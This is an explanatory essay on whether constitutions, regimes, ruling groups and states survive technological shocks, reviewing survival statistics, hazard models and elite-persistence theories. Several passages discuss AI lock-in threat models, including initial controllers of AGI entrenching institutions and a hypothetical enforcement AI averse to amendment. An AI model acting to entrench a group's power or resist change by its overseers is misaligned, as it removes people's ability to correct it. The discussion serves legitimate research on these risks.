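# Do political institutions persist through transformative technological shocks?

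## What counts as an institution surviving a technological shock?

Political institutions are the lasting rules and bodies that determine who holds power in a society and how they may use it. Examples include constitutions, monarchies and the franchise (the rules on who may vote). Historians, economists and political scientists have long studied what happens to these institutions when a new technology transforms the economy or the flow of information, as printing, industrial machinery, broadcasting and the internet did. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since taken up the question, and some argue that whoever first controls very advanced AI could fix a society's institutions in place for far longer than any past ruler did.

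It can be hard to say whether an institution has survived. Britain entered the Industrial Revolution with a monarch, a House of Commons and a House of Lords, and it still has all three. But Spychal calculated in *How many people could vote in the UK* (2026) that at most 16.6 per cent of adult men were on the electoral register in 1847, whereas men and women have voted on equal terms since 1928. The last hereditary peers lost their right to sit in the Lords on 29 April 2026. According to the House of Lords Library, 85 of them still held seats that March, and the government gave 29 of these peers life peerages, which allowed them to stay.

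The monarch may still refuse the assent that turns a bill into an Act, according to UK Parliament's *Royal Assent*, though assent is now treated as a formality. Queen Anne was the last to refuse it, in 1708, over a bill on the Scottish militia, according to UK Parliament's chronology of the period. The first factories came decades later, so industrialisation cannot have ended the royal veto. Someone who compared the Britain of 1700 with the Britain of 1900 and attributed every difference to steam would wrongly include the loss of the veto.

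### Five things that can last or end

People who disagree about survival are often looking at different things. Five are worth keeping apart: leaders, ruling groups, formal rules, states and values.

Leaders are the individuals in office. They can change while the rules stay the same, as when George I succeeded Anne in 1714 under an Act that Parliament had already passed. A ruling group is the class, party, family network or officer corps that supplies the leaders and takes most of the benefits, and it can outlive the arrangements that brought it to power. The economist Daron Acemoglu's *Nobel Lecture* (2025) mentions Egypt's generals, who kept their position in a changing economy partly by becoming business owners.

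Formal rules include the regime, the rules by which a country's leaders gain and keep office. One state can pass through several regimes, as France did when it went from monarchy to republic to empire and back to republic between 1847 and 1871. Rules can also outlast the state that made them. England and Scotland ceased to be separate states in 1707, but the new British Parliament kept the English Parliament's procedures with little change.

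Values are what people think right and, more narrowly, what those in power want done. They can outlast the regime that taught them, and they can change even when the wording of every law stays the same. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers the persistence of values much more important for the long-term future than that of any person or regime. His claim is about importance, so it gives no reason to expect values to last longer than anything else on the list.

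Evidence about one of the five does not apply to the others. For instance, the average time dictators stay in office is little help in estimating how long constitutions last on average.

Whether an institution has survived also depends on how broadly "institution" is defined. The economic historian Douglass North called institutions "the rules of the game in a society", and his definition covers informal constraints as well as written law. Acemoglu likewise counts the way people interpret and enforce a law as part of the institution. On that view the royal veto ended in the eighteenth century, although it still exists under the formal rules. Neither view is mistaken, so any account of survival needs to record an institution's form separately from how it works in practice.

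### Where technology enters

The standard terms for the gap between an institution's form and how it works are de jure and de facto power. De jure power is power that the formal rules assign, such as the right to vote or to veto. De facto power comes from money, weapons, organisation or the ability to disrupt, regardless of the rules. A modern British monarch has a de jure veto but no de facto power to back it. Medieval peasants had no constitutional say, but they occasionally had enough de facto power to revolt.

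Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, connect the two kinds of power in a loop. In simplified form, with *t* for the present period and *t+1* for the next, it runs:

- political institutions (*t*) → de jure power (*t*)
- distribution of wealth (*t*) → de facto power (*t*)
- both kinds of power (*t*) → economic institutions (*t*) and political institutions (*t+1*)
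- economic institutions (*t*) → distribution of wealth (*t+1*)

Without a shock, political institutions and the distribution of wealth tend to reproduce themselves, because those who hold power write the next period's rules and the rich can pay for influence that keeps them rich. A new technology can disrupt this by moving wealth or fighting strength to people whom the rules exclude. Their de facto power then outgrows their de jure power, and they may be able to force a change in the rules.

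This suggests that a technology should count as transformative here if it changes who produces wealth, who can fight, or who can inform and organise others. Gunpowder, the printing press and the factory plainly qualify. A better anaesthetic may not, even if it saves millions of lives.

The framework covers the last of the three criteria in less detail than the others. De facto power depends partly on whether a group can solve its collective action problem, which means getting its members to act together when each would rather let the others take the risk. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson wrote that no satisfactory theory explained when groups succeed at this, so they concentrated on wealth. But printing, broadcasting and the internet work largely by affecting whether groups can act together.

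### Persistence, path dependence and critical junctures

Persistence is how long a state of affairs lasts once it has come about. Path dependence, by contrast, means that a later outcome depends on an earlier event that could easily have gone otherwise. An institution can disappear and still influence what replaces it. Acemoglu gives the example of Costa Rica and Guatemala, which had both belonged to the colonial Kingdom of Guatemala. After independence, both countries changed their institutions so much that little persisted in its original form, but Guatemala's became far more repressive, partly because the two had started with different farm sizes and Indigenous populations.

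This may be the more common pattern. *Institutional Change and Institutional Persistence* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2020) argues that most institutions are in constant flux and that economists and political scientists have overemphasized stasis. It also argues that past choices shape both the direction of later change and the response to shocks.

Scholars also use "historical persistence" for the lasting effects of a cause that may no longer exist. A study can therefore be right about a lasting effect without showing that any institution survived. In Broadstreet's *The Persistence of Historical Persistence*, a preview of a review article, the political scientists Cirone and Pepinsky define historical persistence as causal effects that operate over a decade or more and explain differences between places. About half of the studies they collected from leading journals trace effects over decades,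 and 47 per cent trace them over centuries.

A critical juncture is a short period in which a shock makes large institutional change possible and small differences between societies matter greatly. Acemoglu names three: the onset of European colonialism, the spread of industrial technology, and the present age of AI. He could judge the first two in hindsight, after societies had visibly diverged, but the third is a forecast.

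### Lock-in

Writers on the long-term future use a stronger term, lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a given time if, before that time, there was notable uncertainty about how it would turn out and, afterwards, far fewer outcomes have any real chance. Human extinction would be an example. Uncertainty here means the uncertainty of an extremely well-informed observer who had watched millions of similar civilisations run their course.

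An older definition, in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), describes lock-in as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. This definition is hard to apply because it requires specifying for whom change is impossible. Suppose a government builds an AI system to enforce a constitution and gives it a strong aversion to amendments. The system may be fully able to amend the text, so whether change is possible depends on whether we count options the system has but does not use, and there is no obvious answer. MacAskill's related objection in the Forethought essay is that a test of impossibility misses rulers who could reform their society tomorrow but never will, even though they are a central case of what people fear from lock-in.

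*Here Are The Pathways*, a post on threat models for lock-in, instead defines lock-in as something staying the same for a very long time, on the scale of centuries or millennia, though its author admits that this definition is a bit vague. It also leaves out events that have large, lasting effects without keeping anything the same. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after the arrival of advanced AI, the winner's system of government might change many times afterwards, but the result of the contest could still shape everything that followed.

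The uncertainty-based definition has problems too. Its proponents acknowledge that it does not distinguish a ruler who rashly imposes a first idea on everyone from a society that has reflected for a long time, remains open to argument, and is unlikely to change its mind. It also draws no sharp line, since "notable" uncertainty is a matter of degree. MacAskill concludes that lock-in is basically a large amount of predictable path dependence. That seems right, so anyone claiming lock-in should specify which feature is locked in, how much less uncertain it has become, and for how long.

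### How researchers test claims about the past

Researchers cannot observe the nineteenth century without steam power, so they compare places and periods that differ in useful ways.

A regression estimates how much one quantity tends to differ when another does, usually by fitting a line through the data. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) describes a regression in which former European colonies with an urban population share five percentage points higher in 1500 had about a third less income per person in 1995. Researchers can add other variables, such as climate or religion, to see whether the relationship holds among otherwise similar countries. By itself, however, a regression shows only that two things go together, and a third factor may cause both.

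One way round this problem is to use an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. To estimate the effect of institutions on income, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson used the death rates that European settlers faced in different colonies. They reasoned that Europeans settled where they could expect to survive, and that settlers pressed for institutions that protected ordinary people's property. In Acemoglu's updated figures, a one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of settler mortality means a death rate about 2.7 times as high. On average, a colony with that much higher mortality now scores 0.41 points lower on the World Bank's Rule of Law index, and the logarithm of its income per person is 0.61 lower. If mortality affects modern income only through institutions, one index point raises log income by 0.61 divided by 0.41, or about 1.5, which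 is more than a fourfold difference in income.

The estimate depends on the assumption that settlement affected incomes only through institutions. Settlers also brought skills and education, which could have raised incomes independently, so the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences advises treating the exact estimate with caution.

Researchers can compare neighbouring places that lie on either side of a boundary and fell under different rules. The economist Melissa Dell studied the *mita*, a system of forced mine labour in Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. Modern household consumption was 25 per cent lower inside the old boundary than just outside it. Villages a few kilometres apart usually share a climate and much of their history, so the boundary is a plausible cause of the difference. The *mita* no longer exists, so this is a lasting effect and not a surviving institution. Nearby places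 also tend to resemble each other, which is called spatial autocorrelation. A hundred villages in two valleys may therefore provide little more independent evidence than two villages would, and a researcher who treats them as a hundred separate cases will be too confident.

Country fixed effects compare each country with itself over time, so anything constant about a country, such as its distance from the equator, drops out. Richer countries tend to be more urban, for example, but geography might explain both. Nunn and Qian found that the link also holds with country fixed effects. The method does not account for other things that changed in a country at the same time, and such changes are common when a new technology arrives.

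The hazard rate is the chance that an institution that still exists will end within the next year. If two of 100 constitutions end within a year, the hazard rate is 2 per cent. If the rate stayed at 2 per cent, about 36 of the 100 would last fifty years. If a new technology doubled it to 4 per cent, about 13 would. Calculating a hazard rate also uses data on institutions that have not ended yet. An average lifespan based only on constitutions that have ended is too short, because it leaves out the long-lived ones still in force.

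### Two questions

The historical question is what happened to leaders, ruling groups, formal rules, states and values when earlier technologies changed who had wealth, force or the means to organise. The other question is whether AI changes the causes of those outcomes. This is a separate question because a record of frequent upheaval is a guide to the future only while the causes of upheaval remain.

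*AGI and Lock-in* lists four reasons why governments have failed to last: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technological or social change that favours new values, and rebellion from within. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could weaken all four. MacAskill's comparison to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins and then comes to rest, shows only that past instability is compatible with later stability.

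The initial controllers are the people, firms or states that direct the most capable AI systems during the transition to AGI. If the old causes of turnover remain as strong, historical hazard rates are a fair first estimate of how long these controllers and their institutions would last. If AI removes some of those causes, the rates are too high. They could also be too low, since *AGI and Lock-in* notes that machines that think much faster than people might also speed up wars and shifts of power.

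## How long do constitutions, regimes and states usually last?

Researchers estimate that half of written constitutions end within about two decades and half of autocratic regimes within fourteen years, while premodern states lasted about two centuries on average. These figures measure different things, and each depends on what the researchers counted as an ending.

### Constitutions

Only half of national constitutions last more than 19 years, according to *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), a book by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton. Their earlier working paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), sets out the method. It covers 792 constitutions in independent states between 1789 and 2006, of which 192 were still in force at the end of that period. It does not include the United Kingdom. The median lifespan in the paper is 18 years, and about 7 per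 cent of constitutions last less than two years. The average is 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa.

Elkins and colleagues consider a constitution to have ended when a government suspends it or replaces it without following its amendment procedure. Such replacements usually change the text more than amendments do. Comparing texts on 92 features, they found a correlation of 0.98 between a constitution before and after a year of amendments, but 0.53 between a replacement and its predecessor. South Korea is an exception, having had six republics, each with a thoroughly revised constitution, and made every revision through the formal amendment process.

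A constitution can also last much longer or shorter than a regime. Chile's 1980 constitution, which the dictator Augusto Pinochet commissioned, remained in force (with many amendments) after the country became a democracy. The Dominican Republic wrote 29 constitutions from 1844 onwards, but according to the paper, its government stayed authoritarian throughout.

### Design against wars and crises

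Elkins and colleagues trace most replacements to a head of government who finds the constitution's limits inconvenient. That leader can accept the limits, amend or reinterpret them, or discard the constitution. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. In the 1990s the presidents of Brazil and Argentina also wanted to run again, but they obtained amendments and their constitutions survived.

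Shocks make a constitution more likely to end. Other things being equal, a coup multiplies the yearly risk by about 2.2, and defeat in war multiplies it by about 1.5. Each new constitution in a neighbouring country in the previous five years raises it by about 12 per cent.

Several design features are associated with a lower risk of a constitution ending. Where courts can review whether laws are constitutional, the yearly risk is about 43 per cent lower. Ease of amendment seems to matter most. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average has an estimated 70 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, against 13 per cent for one that is one standard deviation harder to amend than average. Longer texts lasted slightly longer, although Elkins and colleagues had expected detailed constitutions to end sooner. The evidence that inclusion helps is weaker, since ratification by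 the public or an elected convention was associated with longer-lasting constitutions in democracies but not in autocracies.

An amendment rule can matter more than a coup, partly because in the statistical model a coup raises the risk for only three years, whereas the amendment rule affects it every year. A constitution with a yearly risk of 3.6 per cent has about a 10 per cent chance of ending over three ordinary years, and about a 22 per cent chance over the three years from a coup. That fits the paper's finding that over half of constitutions survive even major shocks.

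Politicians can completely overhaul a constitution that is easy to amend and call the change an amendment, as politicians in South Korea did. Part of the longer lifespan of flexible constitutions may therefore come from documents that kept their title while their rules changed. Cooperation between parties may also explain some of the difference, if it makes countries more likely both to write flexible constitutions and to keep them.

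### From a median life to a yearly risk

If the hazard is a constant *h*, the share of constitutions still in force after *t* years is e^(−*ht*). With a median of 19 years, half are still in force at 19 years, so *h* = ln 2 / 19, or about 3.6 per cent a year. About 2.6 per cent would then last a century.

The risk that a constitution will end is lower at later ages. If the risk were constant, the working paper's median lifespan of 18 years would imply that 15 per cent of constitutions last fifty years. The paper estimates that 19 per cent do, and another passage gives 25 per cent.

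Elkins and colleagues used a Weibull model, a standard formula for lifespans. In it the surviving share is 2^(−(*t*/*m*)^*k*), where *m* is the median life. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and falls with age if *k* is smaller. A median of 18 and a 19 per cent chance of reaching fifty imply a *k* of about 0.86, and the 25 per cent figure implies about 0.68. The consequences for old age are large:

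| Hazard | Reaches 50 | Reaches 100 | Reaches 100, having reached 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (*k* = 1) | 15% | 2% | 15% |
| Falling (*k* = 0.86) | 19% | 5% | 26% |
| Falling faster (*k* = 0.68) | 25% | 11% | 44% |

The figures for a century are extrapolations, because few constitutions last more than fifty years. The smooth curve also doesn't show that the estimated risk peaks near ages ten and thirty-five and drops clearly only towards fifty. All three rows assume that future constitutions will face the same dangers as past ones, but advanced AI might change those dangers.

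The hazard for a group of constitutions can fall with age even if none of them grows stronger, because the weak ones tend to fail first. Suppose that 50 of 100 constitutions are fragile, with a constant yearly risk of 10 per cent, and 50 are sturdy, with a constant risk of 1 per cent. The group's hazard starts at 5.5 per cent. After thirty years about 2 fragile and 37 sturdy constitutions remain, and the hazard is down to 1.5 per cent. Real constitutions may well gain authority as citizens get used to them, but we cannot tell from the hazard curve alone whether that is happening or the weak ones are just failing early.

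### Regimes

The main source on autocracies is a dataset that Geddes, Wright and Frantz introduced in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014). It covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people. They define the end of a regime as a change in the rules about which group supplies the leaders and controls policy. The median regime lasted 14 years, but military regimes and personalist ones (where a single ruler controls policy and appointments) lasted eight. About 13 per cent of military regimes fell in a given year, compared with 2 per cent of monarchies.

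Autocratic leaders tend to fall sooner than their regimes. Geddes and colleagues put the average time until a leader's removal at about seven years, and only about 45 per cent of leadership changes also ended the regime. Autocracy itself lasts longer still, because more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy. The median unbroken period of undemocratic rule was 23 or 28 years, depending on the measure.

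These durations depend heavily on how much change counts as a new regime. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as one regime under two shahs. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) splits the same period at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and at the coup of 1953, which removed an elected prime minister and left the shah in personal control. For the countries and years that both datasets cover, Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic periods, while Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes. Regimes in the Djuve dataset are shorter largely because it counts smaller changes as the end of a regime.

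### States

For premodern states, by contrast, the risk of ending seems to have risen steeply over the first two centuries and then levelled off (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, *The vulnerability of aging states*, 2023). The study used 324 states from between 2000 BC and AD 1800, which lasted about 200 years on average, according to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023). If the risk had been constant, that average would mean a risk of about half a per cent a year.

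The rise in hazard with age is more informative than a fall would have been. The early loss of fragile states should make the group's hazard decline, so an increase suggests that individual states became more vulnerable as they aged. Scheffer and colleagues mention environmental damage, growing inequality and increasing complexity as possible reasons, but they do not test them. Missing records could also explain the rise. A kingdom that lasted eight years is less likely to have left records than one that lasted eighty, and if many short-lived states are missing from the data, young states will look safer than they were.

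Defining an ending is a problem here too. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, explains that the end dates reflect rough agreement among historians, who rarely define the end of a state. Some entries end with a complete collapse, others with a change of political form, such as Rome's from republic to empire, or merely with a new dynasty, as in China. In the last two cases, the data measure how long a regime or ruling group lasted more than how long a state did.

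Not all studies find that risk changes with age in the same way. Kemp cites earlier work on 42 ancient empires in which the risk of ending was the same at every age. *The Age of the State and Sociopolitical Destabilization*, a preliminary statistical analysis, found that states more than 200 years old had over 30 times less political instability than the youngest ones. But that study measured unrest, and a state can survive a great deal of it. Scheffer said in the Resource interview that his team left out modern states partly because they behave differently, and that modern technology may stabilise them. The 200-year figure is therefore a poor guide to a present-day state's prospects.

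### Do endings follow new technologies?

Regime breakdowns cluster in time. In data from 1789 to 2016, Djuve and colleagues found two long periods of frequent breakdown, 1798–1881 and 1913–1995, each followed by a lull. About 20 per cent of the world's regimes fell in 1848, and nearly as many did in the years just after each world war. From 1880 to the First World War, between 1 and 5 per cent fell each year.

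These dates line up better with wars and waves of revolution than with inventions. Electric power and the telephone spread during the first lull, and the web spread during the second. This is only weak evidence against a role for technology, because inventions reach different countries at different times and their political effects may take decades to appear.

None of these datasets directly tests whether institutions persist through technological shocks. Djuve and colleagues sort breakdowns into coups, uprisings, wars, reforms guided by those in power and several other types. Coups are the most common type if military and other coups are combined. But these categories describe how a regime fell, and technology could help cause any of these types of breakdown. If railways helped one army defeat another and the loser's regime collapsed, Djuve and colleagues would classify the breakdown as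 a war. They list communications and military technology among the factors that might have changed the causes of breakdown over time, but they did not measure either.

Elkins and colleagues come slightly closer, because they included energy use per person as a measure of economic development. Constitutions lasted longer in countries that used more energy, which is weak evidence against the idea that industrial economies shorten the lives of constitutions. But this compares levels of development, and constitutions may be most at risk while a country is industrialising. With the other factors held equal, the yearly risk of ending was also about 70 per cent higher for constitutions adopted after 1945 than for those adopted before 1919. New technology is one of many possible explanations.

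A proper test would compare when a given technology reached each country with when that country's institutions ended. It could not treat every war or coup as a rival explanation, because the technology may have had its effect through some of them.

### The long-lived exceptions

The US Constitution has been in force since 1789, but drawing conclusions only from constitutions that lasted is an error called survivorship bias. Ginsburg and Melton say that inclusion, detail and flexibility help constitutions endure. The US Constitution is weak on all three, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014): a small group wrote it, it is short on detail, and it is very hard to amend. Norway's constitution of 1814 has also lasted, and the two professors credit its flexibility, in a paper for a programme that Norway's foreign ministry funded. Researchers also need to study constitutions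 that failed, because two survivors with opposite designs cannot show which design works.

Some constitutions can also be expected to last a long time by chance. If 900 constitutions each had a constant 3.6 per cent risk of ending every year, about 23 would reach a century, given enough time. The Local reported that 14 of roughly 900 had done so as of 2014. That share, 1.6 per cent, understates a constitution's chance of lasting a century, because many of the 900 were adopted too recently to have reached that age.

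The US Constitution's survival is harder to explain by luck alone. At a constant hazard of 3.6 per cent a year, the chance of lasting 237 years is about 1 in 5,700. With the milder of the two falling hazards in the table, it is about 1 in 540. Something about the document or the country probably helped, and judges have certainly reinterpreted the text a great deal while its wording stayed much the same.

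The papacy is a more extreme case, and it does not fit well into any of these datasets. Kemp left out the Papal States, the territory that popes ruled in Italy, as one of thirty entries with doubtful statehood or disputed dates. Italy took the last of that territory in 1870, but the office of pope continued, so a religious office can outlive its state. This one case is weak evidence of how often that happens, since a fair estimate would also have to include offices that ended, such as the Ottoman caliphate, which Turkey abolished in 1924.

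## How can a ruling group keep power while the economy changes?

The survival data show that particular institutions often end, yet economic arrangements and the people who profit from them can last much longer. In *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a convincing theory of persistence has to explain both facts. They propose that a ruling group that loses power under the formal rules can regain it by other means. Other theories hold that a ruler may keep out a threatening technology, that a group may refuse one reform because it fears that more will follow, or that people may have built so much around an institution that replacing it is no longer worthwhile.

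### Buying back lost power

Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, model a society with a small elite and many citizens. The two groups compete for control in every period, which we can think of as a year. The winner sets that year's economic rules and decides whether the country will be a democracy the next year. The elite wins if:

power from elite spending ≥ power from citizens' spending + *ω* + *η*

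Spending here includes lobbying, bribery, taking over political parties and paying for armed force. The term *ω* is the strength citizens gain by organising, which varies unpredictably from year to year. The term *η* is the advantage votes give them, which is zero outside a democracy. So *η* is de jure power and everything else is de facto power.

Suppose that 100 landowners employ 10,000 labourers, who would each earn 20 a year in a free labour market. If the landowners win, they hold wages down to 10, and each landowner gains 1,000. Suppose also that one more unit of spending would buy one unit of power and raise the landowners' chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points. That is worth 1 to a landowner, which just covers the cost. A labourer who spends one unit opposing them gets a benefit worth only 0.01. The labourers therefore spend nothing, although as a group they have as much at stake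 as the landowners.

Now the country becomes a democracy, and votes give the labourers an advantage of 100. The table uses one possible distribution of *ω*, in which each extra unit of spending helps less than the one before.

| | No democracy | Democracy, spending unchanged | Democracy, landowners respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowners' total spending | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| Citizens' advantage from votes | 0 | 100 | 100 |
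| Chance that landowners win | 75% | 63% | 75% |
| Value to a landowner of one more unit | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

The vote helps the labourers at first. But another unit of spending is now worth 1.5 to a landowner and still costs 1, so the landowners spend more until their chance of winning is back at 75 per cent. Each then pays 3 a year instead of 2, and low wages are just as likely as before. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance.

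Full invariance needs several assumptions, and they say what happens when each one fails:

- Money has to buy as much power in a democracy as outside one. If a democracy prevents local violence and the capture of parties, the elite recovers only part of what it lost.
- Each unit of power has to cost the same as the last. If the cost rises, the recovery is again only partial.
- Votes have to add a fixed amount to the citizens' strength. If democracy changes the odds in a more complicated way, the two effects need not cancel out.
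- The elite has to be much smaller than the citizenry. Otherwise the citizens might be the ones who find it worthwhile to spend.
- Spending has to be worthwhile in the first place. If votes give citizens a large enough advantage, the elite may give up, and democracy then becomes permanent.

The last assumption implies that, until the elite gives up, a larger advantage for voters makes the elite slightly more likely to win, because the elite then gains more by avoiding democracy. A moderate democratic reform can therefore make democracy less likely, while a drastic one succeeds because the elite gives up.

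In this model, technology can affect a ruling group's hold on power by changing how much the group gains from holding down wages. Acemoglu and Robinson expect holding down wages to be most profitable in farming, and less so where production is complex and depends on skills and machinery. If industrialisation halved the landowners' gain in the example, from 1,000 to 500, they would spend less on gaining power and their chance of winning would fall from 75 to 50 per cent. A technology that made each unit of their spending buy more power would raise their chance of winning. Technological change could therefore help or hurt a ruling group in this model.

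In the basic model, an elite that wins also abolishes democracy. In a second version, the regime is harder to change than economic policy, so democracy can last a long time while the elite usually gets the economic rules it wants. Acemoglu and Robinson call this captured democracy. Under their assumptions, the elite gets its way on wages even more often than it would without democracy, because its spending also gives it some chance of ending democracy.

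Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is the American South. Former slaves gained their freedom and the vote after the Civil War, but large plantations, low wages and coerced labour lasted until the middle of the twentieth century. Landowners relied on violence, intimidation and limits on workers' freedom to move. They also reversed the change in de jure power by taking the vote away from most Black citizens, so the South is not a clean example of de facto power offsetting de jure power. It also illustrates the model more than it tests it, because Acemoglu and Robinson had the South in mind when they designed the model.

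They compare the reforms in the South with England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and was accompanied by the abolition of trading monopolies. In the model's terms, the English reforms reduced the gains from holding power as well as changing who formally held it, whereas the reforms in the South left the plantation economy in place.

The model also keeps the same people in the elite throughout, so it does not explain how economic rules can survive a change of rulers. This happened in Bolivia, Mexico and much of Africa, where new rulers adopted the worst policies of those they replaced.

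### Why a ruler might refuse a railway

A ruling group may not need to buy back power if it can prevent the change that would take it away. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) explains why rulers might block a new technology even though a richer country would give them more to tax. The technology can make them easier to remove, and rulers who have lost power cannot collect the taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect. Those who benefit from the technology could promise to compensate a fallen ruler, but nothing would force them to pay.

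A new technology might make a ruler less secure for several reasons. It may enrich rivals. It may also move unrest to new places, so that a ruler who used to know where to station troops has to spread them thinly. Or the ruler may have been good at governing the old economy but be less good at governing the new one.

In the model, a ruler allows a technology if

*α* × (chance of surviving with it) ≥ (chance of surviving without it)

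where *α* is output with the technology divided by output without it. The chance of surviving is ½ + *μ* with the technology and ½ + *γμ* − (*α* − 1) without it, and neither can go below 0 or above 1. The ruler's advantage over challengers is *μ*, and *γ* measures how much larger this advantage is if nothing changes. The subtraction of (*α* − 1) reflects the citizens' reason to remove a ruler who blocks progress, since any successor would allow it.

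If the technology raises output by 10 per cent and *γ* is 3, the results are:

| Ruler's advantage | Survives if technology allowed | Survives if blocked | Payoff from allowing | Payoff from blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (*μ* = 0) | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Allow |
| Moderate (*μ* = 0.2) | 70% | 100% | 0.77 | 1.00 | Block |
| Large (*μ* = 0.5) | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Allow |

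A ruler with a moderate advantage over rivals blocks new technology. One with no advantage needs the extra prosperity to stay in office, and a very secure one has nothing to fear from the change. Rulers are also more likely to block a technology if office brings them income that it does not increase, such as rents from land worked by serfs, and less likely if the workforce is well educated.

Acemoglu and Robinson apply this to Russia and the Habsburg Empire in the early nineteenth century. Emperor Francis I of Austria turned down a plan for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and Habsburg officials opposed large factories because they expected factory workers to become revolutionaries. The historians they cite describe similar fears in Russia under Nicholas I (1825–1855). Austria began to promote industry only after the revolution of 1848, and Russia only after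 its defeat in the Crimean War.

This is good evidence about motives, but the claim about Russian railways is overstated. Acemoglu and Robinson write that Russia built only one line under Nicholas. Russia opened at least two, a short line from St Petersburg to Tsarskoye Selo in 1837 and the main line from St Petersburg to Moscow, which Nicholas himself ordered, in 1851.

The paper's economic figures are also inconclusive. It reproduces the economic historian Paul Bairoch's index of industrial output per person, which sets Britain in 1900 at 100. Between 1800 and 1860, Russia rose from 6 to 8 and Austria-Hungary from 7 to 11, while Britain rose from 16 to 64. That fits the theory, but Italy rose only from 8 to 10 and Spain from 7 to 11, and the paper gives no evidence that rulers in either country blocked industry. Slow industrialisation is therefore weak evidence that rulers blocked it. Income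 per person in Austria was also almost the same as in France in 1820 and 1870, although the Austrian figures leave out the poorer parts of the empire.

A more basic problem is that nobody measured how secure these rulers were. Acemoglu and Robinson class the British aristocracy as very secure and the Tsar as only moderately so. Yet the Tsar appointed every minister and could block any policy. Someone who did not know what happened next might well have put him in the top category, and the model would then have implied that he would welcome railways. Since rulers at both ends of the scale behave alike, almost any outcome can fit the model unless researchers measure security first. Acemoglu and Robinson call their interpretations speculative and ask for measures of political competition that would allow a proper test.

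One argument is that rulers care more about losing power than about losing money. Britain supports this argument. Its landowners did not resist industry even though it reduced the value of their land, and they stayed politically dominant for decades, partly by extending the vote gradually. Prussia is a less clear case, because its landowners formed an alliance with industrialists that protected their political position but also obtained tariffs that protected their income.

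### Fear of the next reform

A ruling group sometimes rejects a reform it would like because, according to the essay on institutional change by Acemoglu and colleagues, that reform would make further changes possible. Suppose an absolute monarchy is worth 10 a year to the nobility, a constitution that shares power with rich merchants is worth 12, and full democracy is worth 4. The nobles would prefer the constitution if it lasted. But once the merchants have a share of power, they may join with other groups to extend the vote, which could lead to full democracy.

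If later years count as much as earlier ones, the monarchy gives the nobles 200 over twenty years. A constitution that lasts *t* years before it becomes a democracy gives them 12*t* + 4(20 − *t*), or 80 + 8*t*, which is less than 200 if the constitution lasts less than fifteen years. If the nobles expect it to last ten, they keep the monarchy, even though everyone might prefer the constitution.

Under this theory, a guarantee against the second reform makes the first one easier to achieve. A new technology can also affect reform before it changes how much power anyone has. If cheap printing led the nobles to expect that the merchants would soon lose control to a mass movement, the nobles would have more reason to refuse the constitution now. Fear of later changes could therefore make institutions look most stable when the groups around them are changing fastest.

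The theory does not imply that stability is normal. Acemoglu and colleagues see most institutions as constantly changing and treat complete standstill as an extreme case. Constitutions end so often that the fear of further change must often fail to prevent a first reform. For that fear to prevent reform, a group must foresee the later steps and have enough power to stop the first one, and many governments have had neither the foresight nor the power.

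### Increasing returns

An institution can also last without anyone defending it. Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that each step in a political direction can make the next step in that direction more attractive. Setting up an institution is expensive, people learn how to work within it, and it becomes more useful to each of them as others adapt to it. For example, parties choose candidates and plan campaigns to suit the electoral system. After a few elections, even a party that the system treats badly has members who owe their seats to that system.

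Pierson uses an urn to illustrate why small events matter much more early in a process than later. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The expected long-run share of red balls is two thirds if the first draw is red and one third if it is black. Once the urn holds 100 balls, the next draw changes the expected share by only about one percentage point.

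In politics, unlike in the urn model, people who gain authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour. Increasing returns can therefore operate alongside deliberate efforts to keep power, and the two are hard to separate in practice.

If institutions become harder to replace as people adapt to them, their chance of being replaced in any given year should fall as they age. For constitutions it eventually does, but perhaps only because the weak ones fail early. This theory of increasing returns also explains stability better than change. A new technology might end an institution by making the skills and organisations built around it useless, but researchers could predict this only if they knew which skills and organisations sustained the institution.

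### The Black Death as a critical juncture

The critical-juncture account focuses on moments when institutions break from an established path. Its standard example, from Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Nations Fail* (2012), is the fourteenth-century Black Death. In the retelling by technology-policy researchers Nagar and Eaves (*Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, 2026), the plague killed 30 to 50 per cent of Europe's population, and the shortage of workers pushed wages up. Lords in eastern Europe used their power to hold wages down, and serfdom grew stronger there, while in the west workers gained bargaining power and feudalism weakened.

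The book traces this divergence to small differences before the plague. Eastern lords were somewhat better organised and held larger estates, and western towns were somewhat stronger.

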